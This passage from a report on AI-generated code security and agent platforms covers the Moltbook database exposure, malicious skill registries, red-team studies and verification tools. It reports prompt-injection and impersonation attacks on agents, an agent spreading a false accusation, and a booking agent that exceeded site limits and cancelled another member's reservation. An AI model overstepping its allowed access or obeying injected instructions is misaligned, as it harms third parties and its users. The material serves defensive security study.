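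*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 24 programs. After ten rounds, a static scanner found more flaws than at the start in 43.7% of GPT-4o's programs. For GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, only 4% to 11% had more, and the average change was close to zero. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's because they count only serious flaws. Still, the results are evidence that repeated AI editing doesn't inevitably make code less secure.

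A scanner can miss this kind of damage, though. In one case, a user asked for simpler code, the model deleted a function that checked visitors' input, and the scanner reported nothing.

Building a program in stages also lowers the share of answers that are both secure and correct, mostly because more answers don't work. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (Rawal, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) split single tasks into three successive requests. When each request added a feature, GPT-5's secure-and-correct rate dropped from 51.4% to 34.9%, while its share of working but insecure answers rose by only one percentage point. Among the answers that worked, 75% were secure, down from 83%. Unrelated earlier requests didn't cause a comparable drop, so conversation length wasn't the main cause.

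The best test of current agents covers ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) tested ten agents on 73 features, each built in two to ten stages, with every stage after the first building on the agent's own earlier code. The agents passed 62.7% of first stages but completed only 28.5% of whole features. In 72.9% of the later stages that failed, an error from an earlier stage was at least partly responsible, and after a failed stage the agents overlooked the earlier error 94.9% of the time. They seldom broke code that already worked. If security flaws follow the same pattern, unnoticed old flaws will be a bigger problem than agents gradually ruining good code.

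Repeated edits can improve security when each round includes a security check. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) examined models that wrote settings for cloud services and then had up to five chances to fix problems a scanner had flagged. The share of security checks passed rose from 73% to about 83%. A repair clearly broke an existing protection in 3.3% of cases, or 13.8% on a looser count. The models dated from 2024, and the same scanner both guided and graded the repairs.

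Evidence from real projects is thinner. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* traced 464,900 problems that AI-labeled commits had introduced and found that 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. The number still present keeps growing, but it includes problems of all kinds and could be growing simply because agents write more code. Nobody seems to have followed individual vulnerabilities in real projects to see how often agents copied them.

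### Whether agents learn from a fix

Copying would matter less if agents avoided flaws they had already fixed, but *PRECEPT* (Guo, Patir and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that they do. It tested three coding agents, all running on Qwen3.6. When shown a failing security test, the agents fixed the flaw 85.7% of the time. In a new session, they then wrote a flaw of the same CWE class in 26.7% of attempts, compared with 27.5% for agents that had never fixed one.

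None of the agents saved a note about the fix without being asked. Keeping the fix in the conversation reduced repeats from 36.7% to 13.9% on variants of the same problem, but didn't help on different problems with the same type of flaw. A rule written for the particular kind of code lowered the rate from 27.5% to 16.7%, while a list of 218 published security principles made no measurable difference.

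Other models may retain more between sessions, but if an agent doesn't remember what it learned in earlier ones, its main guide is the project's existing code. If a developer fixes a flaw in only one of five similar files, the next agent may copy it from the other four.

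## How flaws do more harm when agents share a platform

A flaw in one person's agent usually exposes only what that agent can reach. When many agents share a platform, one flaw can expose all of them, and a compromised agent may then mislead others. A mass exposure has already happened on the social network Moltbook. Harmful instructions have spread between agents in experiments, but there seems to be no confirmed outbreak in everyday use.

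### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, had AI write the whole site, which stored its data in a database hosted by Supabase. Visitors' browsers connect to a Supabase database with a key that anyone can find in the web page's code. The key is public by design, because it is only meant to identify the database. Row-level security protects the data with rules on who may read or change which records. On a site like Moltbook, the rules might let anyone read a post but let only its author change it.

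Moltbook had no such rules. At the end of January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found within minutes that the public key let anyone read and change the whole database. It held about 4.75 million records, including:

- login tokens for 1.5 million agents, each of which would let a stranger post and send messages as that agent
- about 35,000 email addresses, most of them from people who had signed up for a planned product for developers
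- 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to other services

Wiz reported the problem to Moltbook at 22:06 UTC on January 31. The repairs took just under three hours and four separate fixes.

| Time after the report | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 23 minutes | First fix protects the records of agents, owners and administrators |
| 2 hours 7 minutes | Second fix protects private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
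| 2 hours 25 minutes | Wiz finds that anyone can still change posts |
| 2 hours 38 minutes | Third fix blocks those changes |
| 2 hours 44 minutes | Wiz finds more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses |
| 2 hours 54 minutes | Fourth fix protects the remaining tables |

Moltbook responded quickly, but the fix took several rounds because it closed each gap as Wiz found it. A database that blocks every request until someone writes a rule to allow it would not have had these gaps. Wiz suggests that AI assistants that set up Supabase databases could turn on row-level security by default.

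Moltbook was only a few days old, so the exposure can't have lasted long. But another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same mistake independently, and others could have too. Wiz doesn't say whether anyone else used the access, and no misuse seems to have come to light since. But Wiz questions the integrity of the posts, votes and reputation scores from those days, because anyone could have changed them.

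Moltbook briefly went offline and reset its agents' tokens, and it is still running. The incident evidently didn't deter Meta. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported on March 10 that the company had agreed to buy the site and take on its team.

The exposure was smaller than the figure of 1.5 million agents suggests. The database listed only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each, because nothing limited how many agents a person could register. People could also post while pretending to be agents. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) counted about 185,000 active agents on the site. Of these numbers, 17,000 is probably the best measure of harm to people.

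### Keys that open other services

Some agents on Moltbook had sent each other keys to outside services, including OpenAI accounts, in messages they treated as private. One missing database setting on the platform therefore exposed accounts at companies that had made no mistake. Wiz saw the exposed keys, but nobody has shown that an attacker used them.

Fixing the platform doesn't undo the harm from API keys that agents have already shared. Moltbook could reset its own tokens, but only the key's owner or OpenAI could cancel an OpenAI key. An owner who didn't know that their agent had shared the key would have had no reason to cancel it.

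Attackers have already targeted such keys. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that malicious skills on the ClawHub registry installed programs that collected keys for language models, passwords saved in browsers and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. It isn't clear how many people lost anything.

Leaked keys increase the harm per agent. If every agent on a platform leaks keys to three other services, each owner has four accounts at risk instead of one. This multiplies the total number of accounts at risk by four whether the platform has 100 agents or 100,000, so leaked keys alone don't make harm grow faster than the number of agents.

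### Posts as a channel for instructions

404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that strangers could have made agents on the site post anything. This would have given them control of an agent's Moltbook account, but not its access to the owner's email and files. To control the agent itself, an attacker would have had to rewrite a post and rely on prompt injection.

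Wiz changed a post on Moltbook, proving that outsiders could edit posts there. Whether Moltbook's agents would have obeyed a malicious edit can only be inferred from experiments elsewhere.

Malicious instructions might not have stood out. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) analyzed 39,026 posts by OpenClaw agents and found that 18.4% contained wording that could prompt another agent to act. Most replies were neutral, but agents endorsed such posts more often than they objected to them. The 18.4% includes any post with a detectable instruction, so many of these posts were presumably harmless. It also doesn't show that other agents followed the instructions.

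Some agents are hard to mislead. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people tried to make an OpenClaw agent reveal a secret by emailing it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a short list of rules about what it must never do in response to an email.

If each attempt had a 1 in 2,000 chance of working, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one success. Even a 1 in 2,000 failure rate would be far better than the 5% rate Willison had used as an example of inadequate protection. But the attempts weren't a random sample of possible attacks, and the agent had specific rules about email. An agent without such rules, reading a popular post from an account it has dealt with before, may be easier to fool.

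### The Agents of Chaos study

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents with broad powers share chat channels with one another and with many people. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw agents, four running on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could run any command on its own virtual machine, send email, chat on Discord and rewrite its own instructions.

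The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Many involved a single agent that obeyed someone other than its owner. For example, one agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, then supplied the full email, including the number. Another detected an impostor in one channel but accepted the same false name as proof of identity in a new private conversation, where it had no record of the earlier attempt.

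Harm could also spread between agents. One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to follow a set of rules that the researcher could change later. Ash then removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the rules to another agent without being asked. This may have given the researcher a way to influence that agent too, but the study doesn't report that the second agent obeyed the rules.

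In a later test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it to spread a false accusation. Ash emailed everyone on its contact list within minutes. It would have posted the accusation on Moltbook too, but the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

Other attacks failed. An agent refused to publish a disguised message meant to make other agents leak information, and rejected similar instructions that a researcher had put in an image. One agent also made another more cautious. When a researcher asked two agents for the same favor, the first refused and the second complied. The first later warned the second that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the second agreed to stop granting such requests.

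Agreement between agents can be misleading. In one test, an email claimed that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Two agents correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the account that the email said was stolen. Each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation. If the email had been true, both would have been wrong for the same reason.

The study shows that these failures are possible, but it wasn't designed to estimate how often they happen. The researchers looked for single examples of failure and didn't record every failed attack.

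OpenClaw objected that the researchers had turned off guardrails, given the agents broad access to commands and used no sandbox, then presented the results as what ordinary users get. It says the researchers have since acknowledged in the paper that the guardrails were off. The objection is a good reason not to apply the results to a carefully configured agent, especially since some of the tested agents had administrator rights. But it is a less convincing defense of OpenClaw's ordinary settings, which also leave sandboxing off and let the agent run commands without approval.

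The researchers also deliberately broke OpenClaw's rule of one trusted person per agent to find out what strangers could do. Following that rule wouldn't fully protect an agent on Moltbook, because it would still read strangers' posts.

### Malicious and flawed skills

A skill in a public registry can reach every agent whose owner installs it. Koi Security began auditing the ClawHub registry in late January 2026 and on February 1 disclosed that attackers had used it to spread malicious skills, in a campaign known as ClawHavoc. The attackers gave their skills names like those of popular ones and inflated their download counts and ratings. They exploited ClawHub's weak vetting, which at the time required little more than a week-old GitHub account.

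The published audits give very different rates. *ASTELD* reports Koi's first count and a larger, later scan. *Technical Report* (2026) covers a scan of ClawHub in which researchers confirmed malicious skills by hand, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) summarizes a survey of several registries.

| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi's first audit of ClawHub | 2,857 | 341 | 12% |
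| Larger scan of ClawHub | More than 10,700 | At least 824 | About 8% |
| ClawHub skills confirmed by hand | Whole registry | 76 | Not given |
| Public registries, confirmed by behavior | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

The highest rate in the table is about 75 times the lowest. Some of the gap exists because the survey counted only skills whose malicious behavior the researchers had confirmed. The survey also included skills from outside ClawHub, while Koi examined ClawHub during an attack. The count of 76 is a minimum because the researchers didn't have time to check everything their scanner had flagged, and it counts copies of the same skill separately.

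Similar counts can produce different percentages. *SKILLLITE* reports that Cisco counted more than 800 planted skills, or roughly 20% of ClawHub. Those figures imply a registry less than half the size that the larger scan found, so Cisco may have used an older total.

A few attackers can also greatly affect these rates. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* reports that investigators traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to 12 accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. If that account had uploaded only one, the total would have fallen by more than half, with no change in the number of attackers. *MalSkillBench* (2026) also found that 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub reflected a few large campaigns.

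None of these figures measures how many agents were harmed. A malicious skill does no damage unless someone installs it, and the download counts are unreliable because the attackers inflated them. *MalSkillBench* explains that an installed malicious skill can be hard to notice because theft can look like part of the user's task. Collecting credentials, for example, may look like setting up an account. One skill kept running the attacker's code in every later session, even if the user never used the skill again.

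Well-meant skills can also have flaws, and these are closer to what security debt usually means. *Red-Teaming Agent Execution Contexts* (2026) cites an analysis that found exploitable vulnerabilities in 26% of 31,000 skills. If that is right, honest mistakes are more common than malicious uploads were in any of the audits. A flaw in a popular skill could expose all the agents that use it, though there seems to be no documented attack of this kind.

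ClawHub's moderators have to deal with false alarms as well as real attacks. The appeals OpenClaw reports from wrongly flagged authors made up about two thirds of the issues closed that month, but calculating the checks' false-alarm rate would require the total number of flagged skills, including those whose authors never appealed.

Stricter automatic checks would probably produce more appeals, while looser ones would let more malicious skills through. Using several scanners doesn't settle every case, because they can disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) documents such disagreement among three kinds of check on ClawHub. Skills are also hard to scan because the harmful part may be ordinary English. *ASTELD* points out that a skill can mislead an agent without containing any malicious code.

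### Agents that use the flaws they find

A flaw can also cause harm when nobody is attacking. An Australian software developer asked an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 to book a gym class. The agent booked classes months further ahead than the gym's website allowed. It then removed another member from the top of a waitlist, which moved its user up one place. The agent reported that it couldn't put the member back. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to April 30, 2026.

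Accounts differ on why the agent did this. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an AI-generated summary, presents the cancellation as a way to help the user. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026), the agent was testing, unprompted, whether such a cancellation was possible. The public details come from chat logs and screenshots the user supplied.

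The security company Aikido then built an imitation gym website with the same two flaws. The web page limited bookings to the next seven days, but the server didn't enforce the limit. The server also let any member cancel any booking because it never checked whose booking it was, the same kind of missing permission check as in the clinic example. Aikido ran the same model on OpenClaw ten times.

The agent got around the booking limit in nine of the ten runs. In two of them it also canceled another member's confirmed booking before stopping. Aikido says the agent was not prompted to exploit a vulnerability.

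All ten opening prompts told the agent to look at how the site worked behind the page, and several mentioned the seven-day limit while asking for regular bookings. Aikido published no comparison with a plain request to book a class. The nine-in-ten result is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents would do this in everyday use. Ten runs is also a small sample, so the true rate of cancellations under these conditions could plausibly be from 3% to 56%.

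Newer models and newer versions of OpenClaw may behave differently. Anthropic released the model in February, and by late August OpenClaw had published 168 versions since the one Aikido tested. Aikido also ran the model without extended thinking, which lets it reason longer before it acts.

The Hacker News also mentions a more serious case, which Anthropic disclosed in July. A mistake had left a supposedly sealed test environment connected to the internet, and Anthropic's models broke into three real organizations. This happened during security evaluations, so it is less relevant than the gym case to how agents handle everyday requests.

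Still, these cases weaken one common reason for leaving a flaw unfixed, which is that users are unlikely to find it. A gym member who uses only the web page may never discover that the server accepts forbidden dates, but an agent can discover it during an ordinary task. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* concludes that organizations need permission checks on their servers as well as restrictions in the agent's instructions.

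If 1,000 people used such agents on a flawed booking site, and 2% of the agents canceled someone else's booking, there would be 20 wrongful cancellations. With 10,000 agents, there would be 200. This kind of harm grows in proportion to the number of agents, unless the agents share information about the flaw.

### Spread from agent to agent

In experiments, one compromised agent has compromised others. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) tested three agent frameworks in isolation. In each, a single message from an account with no special privileges led to a chain of three compromised agents, with no further human action. A chain that crossed from one framework to another also reached three agents.

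This shows that such attacks don't depend on one product's mistakes. But results from three agents in a laboratory are weak evidence about thousands of agents with different owners, models and settings.

*AgentWorm* (2026) estimates what might happen at that scale. Its researchers measured how often an attack on one agent succeeded in experiments, then used those rates in a model of a disease outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. Nobody observed a spread of that size. The model's central quantity is:

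*new infections per infected agent = agents contacted per cycle × chance that each attack succeeds*

The model assumes that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle. For the language model MiniMax M2.5, attacks succeeded 84% of the time, so each infected agent would infect 4.2 others per cycle. If owners cleaned up 5% of infected agents each cycle, the number infected would at first grow slightly more than fivefold per cycle. One infected agent would become about 27 after two cycles and 700 after four. Most of the 40,000 agents would be infected after seven or eight.

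OpenClaw agents check for new work every 30 minutes by default. If each check-in counted as a cycle, the outbreak would take about four hours, only slightly longer than Moltbook took to finish its repairs. It might be slower in practice, since Shapira and colleagues found that their agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run, partly because of bugs that OpenClaw later fixed.

The projection depends heavily on how often attacks succeed. With five contacts and a 5% cleanup rate, infections would grow only if attacks worked more than 1% of the time. An outbreak would be very hard to stop at the 84% success rate measured for MiniMax, but would die out almost immediately at the rate suggested by the failed email challenge, which was less than 1 in 2,000. That challenge tested a different attack on a different model, so it can't refute the projection, but it shows that the result may not apply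 to every agent.

Cleanup has limited effect when attacks usually succeed. The researchers project that even if owners repaired half of the infected agents each cycle, 37% to 58% of agents would still be infected at any time, depending on the language model. A repaired agent can be reinfected unless someone also fixes the weakness that let the infection in.

### Whether harm grows faster than the number of agents

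No published study seems to have measured whether flaws do more harm when agents share a real platform. The outbreak projection doesn't settle the question either. In that projection, infections multiply quickly over time, but the final share of infected agents is about the same in large and small populations, so doubling the population roughly doubles the number of infections.

*Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) comes closest to claiming faster growth. Its attacks succeeded against a single agent 24% of the time. It then considers a system that carries out an action if any one of its agents proposes it. If the agents' mistakes are independent, the chance that an attack succeeds against a system of *n* agents is:

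*1 − (1 − 0.24)ⁿ*

Under the paper's formula, each added agent raises this risk by less than the one before, although the paper says the risk "accelerates" as agents join. A second agent raises it by 18 percentage points, and a third by 14. However many agents join, the risk cannot exceed 100%, which is about four times the risk for one agent.

Total harm could still grow faster than the number of agents, depending on how much each compromised agent can reach. The table uses the same 24% for two cases, one where each compromised agent exposes only its owner's data and one where it exposes the data of every owner in the system.

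| Agents | Chance that at least one is compromised | Average owners exposed, separate data | Average owners exposed, shared data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 75% | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 94% | 2.4 | 9.4 |
| 20 | More than 99% | 4.8 | 19.9 |

On these assumptions, ten agents expose ten times as many owners as one agent does if their data is separate, and 39 times as many if it is shared. With shared data, harm grows faster than the number of agents only while the group is small. Going from ten agents to 20 only about doubles the harm, because an attack on ten agents already succeeds against at least one of them almost every time.

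Experiments with small groups have produced conflicting results on whether adding agents makes a system weaker. In *Who's the Mole?* (2025), teams of agents discussed programming problems while one member secretly tried to mislead the rest. Accuracy fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six. But *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) found that a lone attacker was generally less successful when the number of honest agents rose from four to eight, because the larger group diluted its influence.

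The difference may come from the task. Honest agents trying to reach a consensus can outnumber an attacker, while a longer discussion of a program gives a misleading idea more chances to end up in the code. Larger teams may also be worse at programming together, even without an attacker.

*WolfSociety* (2026) simulated financial markets in which some agents were harmful. It took more harmful agents to collapse a larger market, but they made up a smaller share of its agents. When markets didn't collapse, a fixed number of harmful agents did less damage in a larger one. So a larger platform might withstand a few harmful agents better, but be more vulnerable if the share of harmful agents stays the same.

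Attackers can also use several agents at once. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) examines how often one, four and 16 agents succeeded on security tasks, and notes that there is little public evidence on the question. It concludes that the results are consistent with larger groups doing better but "do not establish a scaling law".

Moltbook's exposure didn't depend on any of these effects. A single mistake opened its database to everyone, however many agents had joined, so twice as many agents would have meant about twice as many exposed tokens. The site was dangerous because it had grown to 1.5 million registered agents within days, before anyone had checked who could read and change its data.

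## Which checks keep pace with the volume of code

A check keeps pace with AI-written code if a team can apply it to three times as much code without hiring three times as many people. It also has to catch a useful share of flaws without raising more false alarms than the team can handle. The kinds of flaw it misses matter too, because several checks that miss the same kinds are little better than one. Most checks that scale this way miss permission errors. The main exceptions are secure defaults and formal verification, and both work only where somebody has decided in advance who should have access to what.

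### Secure defaults

A secure default is a setting that protects people who never change it. Supabase, which hosted Moltbook's database, had introduced one before Moltbook existed. Supabase (2026) reports that during 2025 it turned on row-level security for every table that people create in its dashboard, and began emailing the owners of unprotected tables. Tables that a script or coding agent created outside the dashboard didn't get this protection unless the owner arranged it. Moltbook's AI probably created its tables that way, which would explain why the default didn't help.

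A broader change began in April 2026, when Supabase (2026) announced that new tables in the standard part of a database would stay closed to the web until someone explicitly granted access, whatever tool had created them. Previously, such a table was reachable over the web as soon as it existed, and only row-level security limited what visitors could do with it. The rollout was due to start on May 30 for new projects and October 30 for existing ones. The company explained that coding agents and scripts now add tables too, often without a person checking the change.

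This protection takes no more work for ten thousand tables than for ten. Its equivalent of a false alarm is an app that stops working because nobody granted access. Supabase's error message names the missing permission so that a coding agent can fix the problem. But an agent trying to make a page work may grant that permission even to visitors who haven't logged in, which would leave row-level security as the only protection again. Existing tables also keep their old access, so the change only prevents new debt.

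Companies that let people build apps by chatting with an AI have added automatic scans. Since June 2026, Lovable (2026) has scanned every app before publication. The scan takes 10 to 15 seconds and looks for misconfigured databases, missing row-level rules and gaps in permissions. Administrators can set it to block publication when it finds a critical problem. It doesn't check the app's own code for logic flaws. That requires a separate AI review, which takes two to four minutes.

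Replit's *Project Security Center* describes similar checks: free scans of third-party packages, a light check of files as the agent edits them, and a scan before publication. Replit can also prepare patches for newly disclosed package flaws, but this feature is off by default. Critical findings block publication only if the owner or organization has turned on that setting.

Nobody seems to have measured how many exposures these defaults and scans prevent. Lovable's only figure is that remembering users' earlier decisions cut ignored findings by about 20%, which reflects how annoying users find the scans more than how secure their apps are. Supabase could provide better evidence by publishing the share of new projects with openly readable tables before and after the change. Even without those numbers, the Moltbook case is a strong argument for closed defaults.

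### Static scanning on every change

Static scanners use few enough resources to run on all new code. OpenClaw runs two, CodeQL and Semgrep, along with OpenAI's Codex Security, to catch weak changes before they merge. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compared the same two scanners with human judgments of AI-written code. The table scales the paper's results to 100 samples.

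| Per 100 samples | CodeQL | Semgrep |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable samples | 39 | 39 |
| Samples flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Flagged correctly | 13 | 21 |
| Vulnerable samples missed | 26 | 18 |

CodeQL missed about two thirds of the vulnerable samples, and a third of its alerts were wrong. Semgrep missed fewer, but nearly half of its alerts were wrong. The people who judged the samples checked each for a single CWE class, so the code may have had other flaws.

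False alarms are a bigger problem when flaws are rarer. On the invented agent platform, 1,000 changes contain 50 flaws. At the rates in the table, CodeQL would catch 17 of them and raise about 100 false alarms, about six for every flaw caught. Everyday changes may set off fewer false alarms than these samples did. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025), Semgrep flagged 91 of 1,200 clean samples, or 8%, compared with about 31% of the secure samples in the other study.

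Published false-alarm rates for code scanners vary widely. *Do Specialist Agents Help Code Verifiers?* (2025) cites Veracode's claim of a rate below 1.1% on selected business code, and a rate of 36.3% for a Checkmarx scanner on a public benchmark. A team can't learn much from either number until it has tried the scanner on its own code.

In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) report the worst detection rate. Their company's tool uses a mathematical solver to find a specific input that triggers a fault. It proved 90 flaws in 250 AI-written programs, and six common scanners together found only two of them. Most of the 90 were integer overflows, in which the result of a calculation is too large to store and wraps around to a small number, so the program reserves too little memory.

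This is good evidence that ordinary scanners miss integer overflows, but a poor estimate of what they miss overall, because the founders' own tool selected the flaws. Proving that some number would cause an overflow also doesn't show that an attacker can supply that number.

Scanners do much better with rules written for the task. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) used CodeQL with rules for particular CWE classes, including some written for the test scenarios. The researchers checked 40 results by hand and found one false alarm and two missed flaws. A platform may therefore gain more from a few rules about its own recurring mistakes than from a large general set. For example, if all its code checks permissions through one standard function, a rule can flag any new web page that never calls it. The rule would catch some missing permission checks,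 but not calls to the function with the wrong user.

### Exploit tests and fuzzing

Once somebody has written an exploit test, it can run on every later change using only computing time, and it raises few false alarms. Most of the work is in writing tests for new features. Coding agents can do this, but Philipp (2026) warns in *The Prover Is the Judge* that an agent which writes both the code and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. No public figures seem to exist on what share of an agent platform's flaws such tests catch.

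Fuzzing requires less foresight, because software generates the inputs and favors those that reach untested parts of the program. One of the best public records comes from Cedar, Amazon's open-source language and engine for writing and applying permission rules. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes testing it every day with millions of random inputs. Each test ran for six hours on four virtual processors. By 2024 the testing had found 21 bugs, not all of them security flaws.

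Fuzzing Cedar's rule parser with random bytes found no bugs, but generating well-formed rules, printing them and checking that the parser read back the same rules found six. Random bytes mostly test how a program rejects invalid input, so a good fuzzing setup needs a person or model that can describe valid input.

The machine time needed for fuzzing grows with the number of components rather than the number of changes. A team that triples its code without adding machines will test each part less thoroughly, but buying machine time is easier than hiring experienced reviewers.

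A fuzzer also has to detect failure. A program that writes outside its memory often crashes, but one that shows a customer somebody else's records keeps running. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoCedar* that showing those records is a defect only if it violates a policy, and that policy isn't written in the code. They suggest this is why the bugs that Anthropic has described in detail from Project Glasswing, its large AI-assisted search for vulnerabilities, are mostly memory flaws.

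A fuzzer can also test for permission errors if the team writes the policy down. Cedar's developers wrote a second, much simpler version of its authorization engine and gave both versions the same random requests. Whenever one version allowed a request that the other denied, one of them was wrong.

### Memory-safe languages

In C and C++, a program can read or write memory that doesn't belong to the data it is handling, and attackers can often use this to take control. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Python prevent this by rejecting the program before it runs or stopping it when the mistake occurs.

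MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) shows how much this removes. Six of the 25 classes are memory flaws of this kind:

- out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787) and reads (CWE-125)
- use of memory after the program has released it (CWE-416)
- three kinds of buffer overflow (CWE-120, CWE-121 and CWE-122)

The top four classes are unaffected: cross-site scripting, SQL injection, cross-site request forgery (in which a malicious page acts as a logged-in user) and missing authorization. Missing authorization rose from ninth place to fourth in a year.

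Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that memory flaws fell below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 as developers wrote more new code in Rust. Android's roughly five million lines of Rust had one known memory vulnerability, which developers fixed before release. Google's historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 memory vulnerabilities per million lines.

The exact ratio isn't reliable, because the Rust figure is based on a single flaw and people have had much longer to find flaws in the old code. But a difference of more than a thousandfold is too large for these problems to explain. Rust changes also spent about 25% less time in review, so this check, unlike most, seems to save reviewers time. Developers had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often.

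Rust programmers can switch off some of the language's protection by marking code "unsafe", which some low-level tasks require. AI models seldom do this when they translate programs from C. In *AdaTrans* (2026), about 1% of the models' working translations contained unsafe code, while the conventional translator c2rust put 98% of its lines in unsafe blocks. AI could therefore make it cheaper to move old code to a safer language.

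Agent platforms written in Python or JavaScript already have most of the benefit of memory safety, though any C code in the libraries they use can still have memory errors. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes that memory safety doesn't prevent prompt injection, unsafe permission decisions or malicious skills.

### How formal verification works

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that code meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs it tries. Someone first writes the specification, which states in a precise language what the code must do. A person or a model then writes the proof, and a program called a verifier checks every step. In some languages, the verifier also finds much of the proof.

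Cedar is a convenient example because its specification is short. Each of its rules either permits or forbids something. One rule might permit people to edit their own task lists, and another might forbid interns to create lists. The engine must then decide every request as follows:

*allow the request if at least one permit rule matches and no forbid rule matches; otherwise deny it*

Disselkoen and colleagues wrote the simple version of the engine in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs. They proved that it follows this principle and that the order of the rules never changes a decision. The simple version has 1,673 lines and the proofs have 5,714. Writing the proofs exposed four bugs in the part of Cedar that checks rules for mistakes, including one that could have made it run forever.

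Customers run a separate version, written in 15,693 lines of Rust, that the proofs don't cover. It is longer partly because it includes optimizations, more helpful error messages and parts that the simple version leaves out. The fuzzing described above tests whether the two versions agree, so assurance for the Rust version depends on both the proofs and very extensive testing.

A correct engine can still enforce bad rules. Cedar has no loops, which makes it simple enough for a solver to compare two sets of rules on every possible request. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes how Amazon uses this analysis on a platform for agents. The platform's gateway can block every tool call by default, allow only what a Cedar rule permits, and analyze new rules before accepting them.

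In one of AWS's examples, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone adds a condition so that the exception applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The longer rule looks stricter, so a tired reviewer could easily miss that it now allows a discount on an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused. The analysis reports the new rule as more permissive. AWS doesn't publish figures on how many such mistakes the analysis catches.

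### Permission rules written by a model

AutoCedar has a model write the rules as well. It starts from requirements in ordinary English and works out everything the rules must allow and the most they may allow. A person or another model reviews the small pieces that make up these two limits. A model then writes the rules, and if they allow too little or too much, the solver usually supplies an example request to help the model correct them.

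This process produced exactly the intended permissions in 178 of 200 test cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. On a separate benchmark that supplied the floors and ceilings, the average task cost less than five cents.

AutoCedar didn't finish three of the remaining 22 cases. In the other 19, it returned rules that had passed all its checks but didn't match the intended permissions. The solver had correctly proved that the rules met their target, but the target was wrong or incomplete.

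Vatsa and colleagues show how this can happen with an app for sharing a musician's unreleased album. The requirement that "band members" may download tracks could become a rule that lets anyone with that role download them, including members of other bands. No later check can detect this, because they are all based on that reading, so someone who knows what the musician wants has to notice it.

### How often models write verified code

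Success rates depend heavily on how much of the work the test has already done for the model.

| Test | What the model gets | What it has to write | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench, June 2026 | Program and specification | Hints that complete the proof | 92.7% of 782 programs |
| Vero, August 2026 | Specifications | Program and proof | 27 of 43 code bases (63%) |
| VeriContest, November 2026 | Description in ordinary language | Specification, program and proof | 7.8% of attempts |

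The DafnyBench result comes from *AxDafny* (2026). In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), agents had 90 minutes for each code base. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications. Those it didn't prove were mostly the hardest, and nine of its 16 unfinished code bases still had more than ten specifications unproved. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight code bases. The VeriContest result, on programming-contest problems, comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.7.

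The tasks also differ in difficulty, so missing specifications don't explain the whole drop from 92.7% to 7.8%. Newer models would probably do better on all three. Progress has been fast. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), models succeeded on only 26.8% of tasks in Lean, the language Vero uses, though on different tasks.

Verified programs are still small. GPT-5.5's typical solution in Vero had 65 lines of program code and 1,077 lines of proof. That ratio would be impractical if people wrote the proofs, but it matters less when a model writes them and a machine checks them.

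Coding agents supervised by Philipp wrote and verified encryption and networking software, and the prover confirmed 49,280 separate conditions. One encryption method took about six hours of supervision, while a junior developer took six weeks to do similar work by hand. Philipp's rough estimate, based on this single comparison, is a 20- to 40-fold saving in time. For most of the software, the proofs showed only that it wouldn't fail while running, not that it computed the right answer.

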